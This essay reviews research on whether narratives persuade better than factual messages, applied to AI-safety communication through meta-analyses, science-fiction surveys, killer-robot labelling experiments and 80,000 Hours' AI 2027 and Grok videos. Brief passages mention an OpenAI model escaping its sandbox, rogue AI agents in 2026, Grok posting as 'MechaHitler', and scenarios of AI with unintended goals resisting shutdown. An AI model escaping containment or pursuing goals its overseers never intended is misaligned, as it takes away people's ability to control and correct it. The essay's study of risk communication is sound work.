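Researchers measure most of these mechanisms by questioning people afterwards. People rate statements about how absorbed they were and how clearly they pictured the scenes (transportation), or how far they shared a character's feelings (identification). They also rate how vivid the story was. To measure counterarguing, researchers often ask people to write down the thoughts they had while reading, and then count the objections themselves.

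Transportation, or absorption in a story, has the most support. In *Using first person narratives about healthcare workers and people who are incarcerated* (2022), people read either stories or expository messages about two groups at high risk from COVID-19. The stories absorbed people more, and those who were more absorbed believed more strongly that keeping their distance would protect vulnerable people. The researchers had registered the prediction about absorption in advance.

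The pooled evidence suggests that absorption explains only a small part of stories' persuasive advantage. Oschatz and Marker combined the studies that had measured absorption with items from Green and Brock's scale. Stories absorbed people more than non-narrative messages did (a coefficient of 0.21), but absorption was only weakly related to persuasion (0.05). Absorption therefore accounted for about 0.01 (0.21 × 0.05) of the stories' advantage, leaving 0.13 that it didn't explain. When researchers questioned people again later, the effect through absorption was no longer statistically significant. Oschatz and Marker advise caution because they had few studies and little statistical power.

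Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret, because researchers can't randomly assign how absorbed people become, just as Roniger couldn't randomly assign fear or hope. Someone may find Priya's story more gripping because they already worry about AI, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that being gripped caused the worry.

The evidence for identification and reduced counterarguing is weaker. Only four of Oschatz and Marker's 14 studies measured identification, and the measures of involvement with characters overlapped too little to combine. Oschatz and Marker present it as an assumption that involvement reduces counterarguing, and they did not test it.

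Another possible explanation is that stories are easier to follow. *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment with 554 people, who found narratives easier to process than non-narrative messages. If this ease explains the advantage, a clearly written essay could achieve much of it without a plot. Like simplified science summaries, though, the essay might also seem more trustworthy than it is.

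### Better than nothing, or better than an essay?

Reviews of this research often seem to disagree about how persuasive stories are, mainly because some measure a story's effect against receiving no message and others against receiving a non-narrative one. If an essay raises concern by 0.20 standard deviations and a story raises it by 0.34, the story's effect is 0.34 compared with no message and 0.14 compared with the essay.

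Iles, Gaysynsky and Chou (2022) used the second kind of comparison in *Effects of Narrative Messages on Key COVID-19 Protective Responses*. In September 2020, they randomly assigned 1,804 American adults to read either three narratives or three non-narrative messages about social distancing. Using three of each reduced the risk that one unusually good story would decide the result, as one good speaker may have done in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study of videos.

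A meta-analysis pools many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) compared stories with control conditions. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covered films, television, radio and podcasts, using 63 comparisons with either no message or an unrelated one. Oschatz and Marker compared stories with non-narrative messages. The table shows the stories' advantage in standard deviations, with Braddock and Dillard's correlations converted to that scale.

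| Review | Compared with | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Control conditions | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Oschatz and Marker, straight afterwards | Non-narrative message | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 | – |
| Oschatz and Marker, later | Non-narrative message | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

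Neither of Oschatz and Marker's results for beliefs is statistically significant. All their other results in the table are, but even those are below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a "small" effect. Braddock and Dillard's high figure for behaviour comes from only five studies.

The result for beliefs matters most here because the AI-safety argument is a series of claims about what is true. Stories changed beliefs by about a third of a standard deviation compared with a control group, but non-narrative messages seem to have changed them about as much. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, another meta-analysis of health research, reports a somewhat similar result, linking statistics to beliefs and attitudes, and stories to what people intend to do, possibly because intentions depend more on emotion.

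An older meta-analysis, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015), also found a small overall advantage for stories. It pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063, equivalent to about 0.13 standard deviations. Stories in audio and video had a significant effect, but printed stories did not. Oschatz and Marker found the opposite pattern, with an immediate advantage of 0.23 in print and 0.08 in audio or video, though that difference could easily be chance. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether films persuade better than short stories.

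The newest comparison, by Rahmani and colleagues, is the least precise. It covers 14 experiments in which the story and the non-narrative message contained equivalent information. For attitudes, the stories' average advantage was 0.44, but the 95% range ran from −0.54 to 1.43, so stories could be much worse or enormously better. No outcome showed a statistically significant difference, and the researchers tentatively conclude that stories may be only slightly more persuasive.

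### A climate story that beat the facts

One large experiment appears to contradict this. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) studied how about 6,000 people responded to the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that pays for measures against climate change. It measured how strongly people believed that the government responds to citizens. Learning about the law strengthened this belief by only 0.07 standard deviations, while watching a short fictional story about climate campaigners, presented as a loose backstory to the law, strengthened it by 0.5.

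The story also changed people's behaviour, which few of the AI studies measured. It increased the number of people who looked for information about climate marches by 54% and donations to lobbying organisations by 19%, while information about the law had no effect on climate advocacy.

But the story and the information did not have the same content. The story connected ordinary people's campaigning with a new law, while a description of the law need not mention campaigning. An article about how real campaigners won the law might have done nearly as well as the film. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants newcomers to act. In Johanna Roniger's experiment, readers of a hopeful article about AI risk were more likely to believe that regulation would work. A story can show somebody successfully changing a policy, which seems a natural way to convey that belief.

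### Does the effect last?

Researchers disagree about how a story's persuasive effect changes over time. In 2007 the psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported that the effect of a fictional story grew over two weeks, possibly because people keep thinking about a story they enjoyed and notice related information afterwards. But people who were absorbed in a plot may have thought little about its message, in which case the story's effect should fade faster than an essay's.

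Oschatz and Marker tested these possibilities using studies that followed people for one to 180 days after a single message. The stories' overall advantage was 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.16 later, too close to tell apart. The researchers conclude that the advantage persists, and that the effects of stories and other messages probably fade at a similar rate.

The gap can stay the same even when both messages lose much of their effect. If the story in the earlier example fell from 0.34 to 0.24 and the essay from 0.20 to 0.10, the gap would still be 0.14, although the essay would have lost half its effect. A stable gap also does not directly contradict Appel and Richter, who asked whether a story's own effect grows, whereas Oschatz and Marker measured its lead over something else.

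The advantage of stories may also shrink over time. Across the studies, longer delays went with a smaller advantage (coefficient −0.002). Oschatz and Marker call this close to zero, but they measured the delay in days. If the coefficient is per day, as it appears to be, the advantage would fall by about 0.12 over two months, which is nearly all of it. The studies with long delays may have differed in other ways, so this is only a reason to doubt that the advantage lasts.

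Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 straight after a film or programme and 0.20 more than a day later, again too close to tell apart. But the two averages come from partly different studies, so studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects are better evidence about fading. In those studies, the effect almost always declined, though some of it occasionally lasted more than a year, so growth over time looks like the exception.

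A producer should probably also discount the averages because stories had smaller effects outside the laboratory. The effects were about 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, in more natural settings, and the field result was not statistically significant. Oschatz and Marker saw a similar difference in their later measurements. One possible reason is that people at home can talk over a film that laboratory participants have agreed to sit through.

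Whether the story is true seems to matter less. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results when they compared fiction with non-fiction. In Rahmani and colleagues' review, programmes made to teach or persuade had almost the same average effect as those made to entertain (0.23 and 0.24), although researchers had usually tested the two kinds on different subjects. A film can evidently influence people even if it was made to entertain them. How science-fiction films have affected beliefs about AI is a separate question, because people watch them over decades rather than once in a laboratory.

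### One victim or many?

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a project that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. Ward and her colleagues wrote two short texts about each of several dangers, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One text was about an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. They drafted the texts with a June 2023 version of ChatGPT and edited them to match in length and tone.

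Researchers recruited 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through Prolific. Each person read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose after every text, and rose more after texts about one victim.

Concern ended slightly higher after the victim texts than after the other version, by 0.06 points (p = 0.016). The post doesn't give the length of the scale, but with two groups of about equal size, that p-value implies an effect of at most about 0.11 standard deviations. Stories have a similar advantage over other messages in health research. Concern rose after both versions, but that rise is harder to attribute to the texts because there was no control group.

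Ward and her colleagues think vividness explains the difference. People rated the victim texts as more vivid, and vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. A caption in the post has this rating reversed, but that must be a labelling mistake, since the rest of the analysis would otherwise make no sense. The researchers also tested whether a single victim made the danger feel more controllable, but this explained almost none of the difference.

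The paper describes the effect as "fully mediated" by vividness because the remaining 0.02 points were not statistically significant. That claim is too strong, since an effect of that size could easily be real. People might also have rated the text as more vivid because they had become more concerned. A better test would keep the single victim and vary how vividly the text described them.

The result fits other research on risk. *The Impact of Narrative Strategy on Promoting HPV Vaccination among College Students* describes an experiment by Janssen and colleagues in which a personal testimonial increased people's sense of risk more than factual information did. But experiments in other fields on whether people care more about one identified victim than about many have given mixed results, so a difference of 0.06 points on a single survey is weak evidence.

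The most compelling text was about somebody harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in an imagined future, while the others drew on news reports, so an invented case can evidently be as compelling as real ones. It's less clear that being invented made the text more compelling, because a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera, and the researchers did not compare a real attack with an imaginary one.

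None of this directly concerns the AI-safety argument, since even the nerve-agent text is about misuse. The post acknowledges that existential risks are harder to present through a victim, because they could affect billions of people and haven't happened. It recommends analogies that are easy to imagine, such as AI systems earning money to rent more computers until there are billions of them, but the experiment didn't include this one.

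A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post doubted that the result applies to the risk of AI takeover, and said that making such stories too specific seemed to backfire. This is only an impression, but there is a plausible reason for it. Each added detail makes a future easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly that way. A reader who doesn't believe that a booking system could cancel an engineer's visit may dismiss both Priya's story and its general point, even though that point doesn't depend on the hotel example.

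### Emails to politicians

Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, tested people who could ignore the message, unlike Ward's participants, who were paid to read. In late 2021, working with a think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators and randomly varied what each received.

Some legislators received an email with a narrative, such as one about competition between the United States and China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic information about the think tank. Each email also invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

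Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Engagement was 30% higher among those who received a narrative than in the control group, and expert information raised it just as much.

The 30% is a relative increase, which could mean a rise from 10% of legislators to 13% or from 1% to 1.3%. It also measures attention rather than agreement. A legislator might open the story about Williams to rebut it, and someone who attends the webinar may leave with the same opinion of facial recognition.

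In the study, facts engaged legislators as much as stories did, which counts against the common advice that politicians need stories because facts bore them. Schiff and Schiff had expected expertise to matter a great deal on such a technical subject, and were surprised that stories matched it. The subject of the email mattered little too, since legislators engaged as much with messages about ethics and society as with those about economics and international competition.

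Other experiments with legislators suggest that the choice of story matters. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes trials of emails about substance use. Compared with an email that had no story, legislators clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender told their own story or explained why they had chosen to study the subject. Legislators opened the email and clicked less often when the sender told somebody else's story. An AI researcher might therefore do better to explain what worries her about her own work than to retell the story of a stranger's arrest, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

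A story can also reduce support for the policy it promotes. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, tested messages about public spending on childcare and found that narratives could lower state legislators' support for it, an effect that click-through rates would not have shown.

### When a story is the better choice

A story should have the greatest advantage with people who would never start an essay. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of narratives may be their ability to attract large and varied audiences, but their review couldn't test this because the experiments gave everyone something to watch. The suggestion seems right for entertainment, since far more people watch films for pleasure than read technical reports for pleasure. But in Schiff and Schiff's experiment, a story sent as a message rather than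 as entertainment attracted no more attention than a fact sheet.

People who resist the message are another promising audience, because they have the most objections to put aside. The finding that stories did somewhat better at reducing prejudice than at changing other outcomes weakly supports this. But resistance to the AI-safety argument often takes a different form. The most common objection in Rethink Priorities' survey was that other problems mattered more. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies of whether stories change what people consider important. The average effect was 0.16, with a 95% range from −0.13 to 0.46, so a writer can't count on a good plot to make people see AI as more important.

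Stories also suit harms that have already happened to somebody, such as a wrongful arrest, because the reader can picture them and see why they were bad without a chain of reasoning. Writers used to have no similar real event for loss of control, but the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox gives them one. An engineer who noticed something odd in the logs could take Priya's place. Such a story could show that a system had escaped, but the reader would still need the argument to understand why a more capable one might do it again, and why people might then be unable to stop it.

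## Has science fiction changed what people believe about AI?

Priya's story would be new to its readers, but most newcomers have been seeing dangerous machines in films since childhood. Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up with or without films like *The Terminator*, so they have compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't, or tested the effect of a single film, picture or phrase. Science fiction has clearly given people ways to picture AI, but there is little evidence that it has made the general public more afraid of AI.

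### Do science-fiction fans think differently about AI?

Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Of these, 560 said they got information about AI from entertainment, and 572 said they got it from the news. Getting information from entertainment had no significant link with believing that AI could take over the world. People who got information from entertainment were more likely to believe that AI could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got it from the news.

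Nader and colleagues also asked participants whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. Among people who thought it did, 108 of 455 (24%) said that AI could take over the world, compared with 33 of 175 (19%) among people who thought it didn't. The paper reports a p-value of 0.005 for this link, but a standard test on these two groups alone gives about 0.2, which is weak evidence of a difference. The published p-value may come from a test that also included the many participants who had no opinion about realism.

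Even a firm link wouldn't show that films had caused the belief, because somebody who already expects machines to take over has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future, 83% of those who found fictional AI realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. The people who found it realistic may have had friendlier films in mind. When participants chose the images they associated with AI, 647 picked helpful robots and 527 picked killer robots.

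A viewer can also reject a film's version of the danger and hold a different one. Before the survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. One participant thought a real catastrophe would look nothing like the film, and that a system brilliant in one way and stupid in another would be more likely to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. That is close to the AI-safety argument, but the participant had probably met the idea before, since the film's machines kill people on purpose.

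Questioning the same people twice is a better way to look for an influence. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and a second survey of 1,205 of them that autumn. Both measured support for AI with questions about its development, public funding for research, and a complete ban. Science-fiction viewing predicted neither how much people supported AI in March nor how their support changed afterwards. The margin of error allows a difference of at most about a quarter of a point, on a scale from 0 to 4, between people who watched science fiction nearly every day and people who rarely did.

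Viewing mattered only in combination with other habits. The table shows the support that Brewer and colleagues' statistical model predicts for the autumn.

| Other habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

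Science-fiction fans who also followed the news became more favourable to AI, while fans who often talked about technology became less so. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly positive in 2020, made helpful AI in fiction seem more plausible and killer AI less so. Conversations may have focused on killer AI because it makes better stories. Brewer and colleagues had predicted the pattern for news but not the direction of the effect for conversations. Accounting for how science fiction combined with news or conversation explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support. If the explanation for the news pattern is right, the news of rogue AI agents in 2026 could have turned the same fans against AI.

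In all of these surveys, viewers' existing tastes could explain why their opinions differ from non-viewers'. Suppose 200 people include 100 technology enthusiasts, of whom 80 watch science fiction, and 100 other people, of whom 20 do. Suppose also that 70% of the enthusiasts and 30% of the others support AI, whatever they watch. Among the 100 viewers, 62 would support AI (56 enthusiasts and 6 others), compared with 38 of the 100 non-viewers. Viewers would be 24 points more supportive even though no film had changed anybody's mind. If people who distrust technology were the ones who enjoyed films about it going wrong, viewers of those films would be less supportive for the same reason.

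Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for each person's attitude in March, along with their age, politics and other characteristics. But a taste for technology could also affect how people respond to six months of news. Asking people how often they watch science fiction also doesn't distinguish viewers of *Star Trek*, where the android Data is a loyal colleague, from viewers of *The Terminator*.

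The surveys are more useful as a record of how people pictured AI. When Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 people for the first thing that came to mind, 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, its murderous computer network. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction. Yet people who mentioned it supported AI, including government funding for AI research, about as much as everyone else did.

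In the same survey, 554 people, or 29%, mentioned robots. When Pew asked a similar question in February 2026, chatbots were the most common answer. The surveys differ in wording and in how researchers grouped the answers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the change suggests that a product people use can replace images from films in their idea of AI within a few years.

### A film with a friendly robot

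*Meaning Through Fiction*, by the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues, tested the effect of watching a whole film. The researchers recruited students from introductory social science classes and randomly assigned them to one of two little-known films from 2012. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his care robot. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who investigate a man with a time machine, and has no robots. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew of either film and analysed data from 56 students with an average age of 21.

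Students who had just watched *Robot & Frank* felt they had a much clearer idea of what a human-shaped care robot was than the control group did, averaging a full point higher on a five-point scale. When the students answered the same questions online about 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points. Few of the experiments on AI messages followed people for that long, and it is unusual for an effect to shrink so little.

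The lasting effect was a feeling of clarity. Students rated statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", but they did not have to name any. Muller's physics students became more confident whether or not they had learned much, so this measure could overstate what the film taught. The film could also have taught something false. *Robot & Frank* shows a machine that can hold a conversation and help with a burglary, so a viewer might form a clear idea of a robot that nobody could build.

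The film did not clearly make students more willing to use a care robot. Willingness was 0.16 points higher than in the control group, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, and 0.12 points higher two weeks later. The abstract nevertheless emphasises an indirect route, in which students with a clearer idea of care robots felt the robots fitted better with their values, and those students were more willing to use one. Multiplying the links together gives a rise of 0.30 points along this route.

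The film could work this way and still have a small overall effect if something else about it put students off, lowering willingness by about 0.14 points to leave a total effect of 0.16. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better can also make people dislike it. That is reasonable, but the study randomized only which film students saw, so the links between clarity, values and willingness could reflect what students already thought of care robots.

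It's also unclear how far findings from a drama about a helpful robot apply to films in which machines rebel. Appel and colleagues expect a neutral or positive portrayal to increase acceptance, and acknowledge that a story about dangerous human pride might reduce it. The result most likely to apply to other films is that a film can give people a lasting sense of what a technology is without making them want it. Similarly, a film about AI risk might help viewers picture an AI system resisting shutdown without making them more convinced that one will.

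Viewers may also keep science fiction separate from their beliefs about the real world. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by David Rapp and others in which people used information from a story to answer questions about real life. They did this less when the story had a fantastical setting than an ordinary one. If this holds for AI, a story set in a present-day hotel would teach readers more than the same story set on a spaceship, but also mislead them more if it contained mistakes.

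### Pictures and labels

Campaigners can use existing science fiction instead of creating their own. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested this in a nationally representative online survey of Americans. Participants saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture. They also read a text that presented AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box, a technology whose dangers get out of control.

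People who read about progress supported AI more than people who read about Pandora's box, but the pictures shown with the text made no difference on average. According to Brewer and colleagues' later account, though, support was lowest when menacing pictures accompanied the Pandora's box text and highest when pictures of friendly robots accompanied the text about progress. A frightening picture may therefore strengthen a frightening text, but it does little by itself.

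The best-studied borrowing from science fiction is the name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on autonomous weapons (those that select and attack targets without a human decision). Critics accused the campaigners of scare tactics. Soon after the campaign began in 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the accusation with a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked how they felt about machines making decisions to kill. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots".

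The wording made almost no difference. With either wording, most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and most supported the campaign. Carpenter explains in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* that the participants were matched on characteristics such as age, income and party. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points. The label could have a small effect that this survey missed, but it can't be the main reason for such widespread opposition.

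An average effect of zero can also hide two effects that cancel out. In the comments on Carpenter's post, one reader worried that the name "killer robots" would make people think of *The Terminator* and laugh. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and found little effect in either direction. But if the name frightened one person in twenty into opposing the weapons and led another one in twenty to stop taking the subject seriously, the average would stay the same. Asking the same people before and after they saw the name, as researchers did in other studies of AI messages, could have revealed this.

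In a later paper, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young looked for an effect on particular kinds of people. They summarise it in an article for the politics site Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans said which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards. The paper and Carpenter's blog post both describe 1,000 people and the same test of wording, so they may draw on the same survey and shouldn't count as two independent results.

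Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. This pattern appeared only among the most devoted viewers.

The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, and prior tastes could explain it, as in the other surveys. But Young and Carpenter randomly chose who would answer the film questions first, so the extra opposition among fans who were reminded of films is experimental evidence that thinking about films affected their answers. This evidence is weaker than the result for the whole sample because devoted fans are a small group.

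Young and Carpenter conclude that public opposition comes more from legitimate fears about the weapons than from scaremongering. They add that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that reminding most people of science fiction doesn't change their answers. If films had made the whole country nervous of armed machines over 30 years, both groups would already be nervous, and a reminder would add nothing. People also don't always know where a fear came from, so they might not mention films even if films contributed.

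*Beyond Robopocalypticism* (Carpenter, 2013) gives a better reason for doubt. Stories about killer robots vary a great deal, and not all of them end in an uprising. Carpenter asks why people use the uprising in politics when Hollywood offers so many other images, and suspects that they were already uneasy about letting machines kill. If she is right, people chose the films that expressed their existing unease. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why the label added so little.

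Reasons seem to change opinions about autonomous weapons more than names do. In a 2016 reply to Carpenter on Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains that he found more support for the weapons when he presented them as more necessary. His result is compatible with hers, because learning that an enemy already has autonomous weapons is relevant to deciding whether to support them, while hearing them called "killer robots" adds no such information.

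The campaigners may not have expected the name to frighten anyone. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) draws on interviews with leading campaigners and observation of campaign events. Carpenter had earlier written on Duck of Minerva that practitioners told her the name was mainly for attracting journalists, and that it seemed to have worked. The campaign also used new films. When a remake of *RoboCop* came out in 2014, the campaign's website published an article headed "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

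A label that attracts journalists can matter a great deal even if it persuades nobody, because an article about killer robots also contains the campaigners' reasons. A survey experiment can't detect this effect, because every participant gets something to read. A borrowed film image might similarly attract readers to an argument about AI safety, even if only the argument can persuade them. The image could also leave them believing, like Carla, that robots will hate us, but none of these studies measured that effect.

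### Dystopias and disaster films

Fiction may have stronger effects on political attitudes that researchers don't usually connect with AI. Jones and Paris ran three experiments on dystopian fiction in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). They found consistent evidence that it made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but no evidence for the common belief that it reduces people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it.

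A dystopian story often shows people fighting a brutal government, so a reader may learn when rebellion is justified without learning anything about technology. This matters to a writer who wants peaceful support for AI regulation, particularly if the story's heroes succeed by blowing up a data centre. But the finding is about willingness to justify violence, which is an attitude. It doesn't show that readers became violent, or that a story about a safety inspector would have the same effect.

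Films about other catastrophes are the closest precedent for films about AI risk, since they also ask viewers to worry about something most have never experienced. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas, on one evening in November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success in mobilising the public. However, its viewers had chosen to watch, and the network followed it with a debate among well-known public figures. Anyone who changed their mind that week might have been influenced by the film, the debate, the newspapers or conversations with other people.

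A similar problem affects *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which Anthony Leiserowitz compared Americans who had seen the climate disaster film with Americans who hadn't. Viewers were more concerned about climate change and more willing to do something about it, even after accounting for their politics and other characteristics. But they had chosen to see a film about climate change, so they may already have been more worried about it than non-viewers of the same age, income and party. Leiserowitz also surveyed people soon after the release, so his results don't show how long any effect lasted.

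In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (2020), Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues randomly assigned people to read either a short story about climate change or an unrelated one, so the readers had not chosen the subject. Those who read about climate change showed small increases in several beliefs and attitudes about global warming, but the differences were no longer statistically significant a month later.

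The fading doesn't conflict with the results for *Robot & Frank*. Appel and colleagues waited only 16 days and found a lasting change in how clearly students could picture a robot, whereas the climate experiment measured concern and belief, which may fade faster. The climate experiment is the closest match to a film about AI risk, and it suggests that reading one story once would make newcomers slightly more concerned for a few weeks. Nobody has tested whether hearing about the same danger again in the news would make the effect last, but newcomers who saw such a film in 2026 would probably have heard about the danger again within days.

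## What do the most-watched AI-safety videos show about their audiences?

Researchers paid or recruited most participants in the experiments so far. One YouTube video about AI risk, however, has had more than ten million views, mostly from people who chose to watch it. Its makers have published detailed figures on cost and viewing, which show that a story about AI catastrophe can hold a very large audience for nine or ten minutes on average. They have no comparable figures on what those viewers understood or came to believe.

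### A forecast told as a story

The video adapts *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* summarises the plot. A company builds AI agents, people lose jobs, and AI systems start to speed up AI research. Governments tighten security, the systems turn out to have goals nobody intended, and the people in charge have to choose between slowing down and racing ahead. Humanity may go extinct. In a better outcome it survives, but a few people hold more power than anyone has before.

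80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and now concentrates on AI risk, released the 34-minute video in July 2025 to launch a YouTube channel, AI in Context. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd, who run and present the channel, wrote in their launch post that they wanted a story people would have a reason to watch before they knew or trusted the channel. They thought a video on why AI might threaten humanity's existence would depend more on viewers' existing trust.

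That seems a sensible guess about what makes people start a video. Once they are watching, the reverse might be true, because a viewer can check an argument step by step but has to trust that a forecast's events are more than invention. The makers included expert interviews and some criticisms of the scenario, which may have helped.

80,000 Hours also mentions that JD Vance, the US vice-president, claims to have read the original report. This shows how far the scenario spread, but not whether it persuaded him. Nobody outside his office is likely to know what he believed beforehand, and he could have read the report and disagreed with all of it.

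### Nine minutes per view

The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The table compares the results that 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* reported in December 2025 for the team's first two long videos.

| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
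| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Viewers watched the AI 2027 video for 1.4 million hours, or about 9.4 minutes per view. That roughly matches the reported 29% of a 34-minute video.

The average doesn't show which parts people saw. If a fifth of viewers had watched all 34 minutes and the rest had left after 3.3 minutes, the average would also be about 9.4 minutes. Unintended goals come late in the scenario's plot, so someone who left early may have learned that AI could advance very fast without hearing why that would be dangerous.

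The cost per hour of viewing was low mainly because the video was popular. Its production cost didn't depend on how many people watched. With 50,000 views of the same average length, each hour of viewing would have cost about $20.

The second video, 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, came out in October 2025 and covered a real event. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, had begun posting as a Nazi-minded troll that called itself "MechaHitler". The video cost slightly more than the first and had less than a third of the views, although people watched a larger share of it.

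The videos also differed in subject, structure and timing, so their view counts don't show that an imagined future attracts more people than a real incident. The team suspects that the second video was less novel, had a weaker emotional climax and was less shareable, since only 1.1% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 4% for the first. *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success* raises the possibility that interest in AI mattered more than either story, and points to an AI video from another channel, Species, that reached eight million views in three weeks.

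### Who watched, and what changed?

Many of the video's first viewers came from 80,000 Hours' newsletter, which goes to about 500,000 people, and YouTube then recommended it to others, so the audience wasn't a random sample of newcomers. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube recommended it rose over time, which the team takes as a sign that YouTube was finding people who liked it even more. Among viewers who pressed "like" or "dislike", 97.3% chose "like". That share should be high when YouTube recommends a video to people likely to enjoy it, so it is weak evidence of how a typical newcomer would react.

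The critical comments are more informative. Some viewers called the AI 2027 video alarmist or too speculative, and others objected that language models are just "prediction tools" that could never become superintelligent. A producer could answer that objection in the next script, as Muller did with common misconceptions in his physics videos. But the retrospective doesn't report how many people raised it.

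The team writes in its retrospective that it lacks good data on who is watching and whether the videos change behaviour. When a reader asked what the team was evaluating for, Messinger replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure, "so we don't know how much impact we're having". She hoped to have a clearer answer within a quarter or two.

The updates that followed contain no such answer. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported that the second video had passed three million views and that the video team had doubled in size. By May, according to 80,000 Hours' job announcement, the first had passed ten million views and the second had won a Webby, an award for online media.

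The team estimates that an hour of viewing might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because video viewers are less likely to be in its target audience and probably pay less attention. At $0.11 per hour watched, the equivalent of one reading hour would cost between $0.33 and $33. This hundredfold range makes the precise cost per hour watched much less useful.

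80,000 Hours had already learned that a large audience may not be the one it wants. According to its 2025 review, it spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The results generally met its expectations, but a later analysis suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it would have liked, and 80,000 Hours cut the spending. By "promising" it means people who might move into important careers. A retired viewer who understood the argument might not count as a success by that measure, though a teacher would consider them one.

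The team tests far more carefully whether people click on its videos than whether the videos change their beliefs. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* explains that the team makes dozens of thumbnails (the small pictures that advertise a video) for each release. YouTube shows competing versions to different viewers, and the results usually settle after about six hours. This is similar to the randomised experiments that researchers use to study persuasion, but it measures only which picture works best.

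When 80,000 Hours announced its third video in 2026, it said the first two had been "circling around the central message" and that it wanted to go through the whole argument for existential risk from loss of control at least once. So a viewer who remembered all of the AI 2027 video might still have been unable to restate the five steps.

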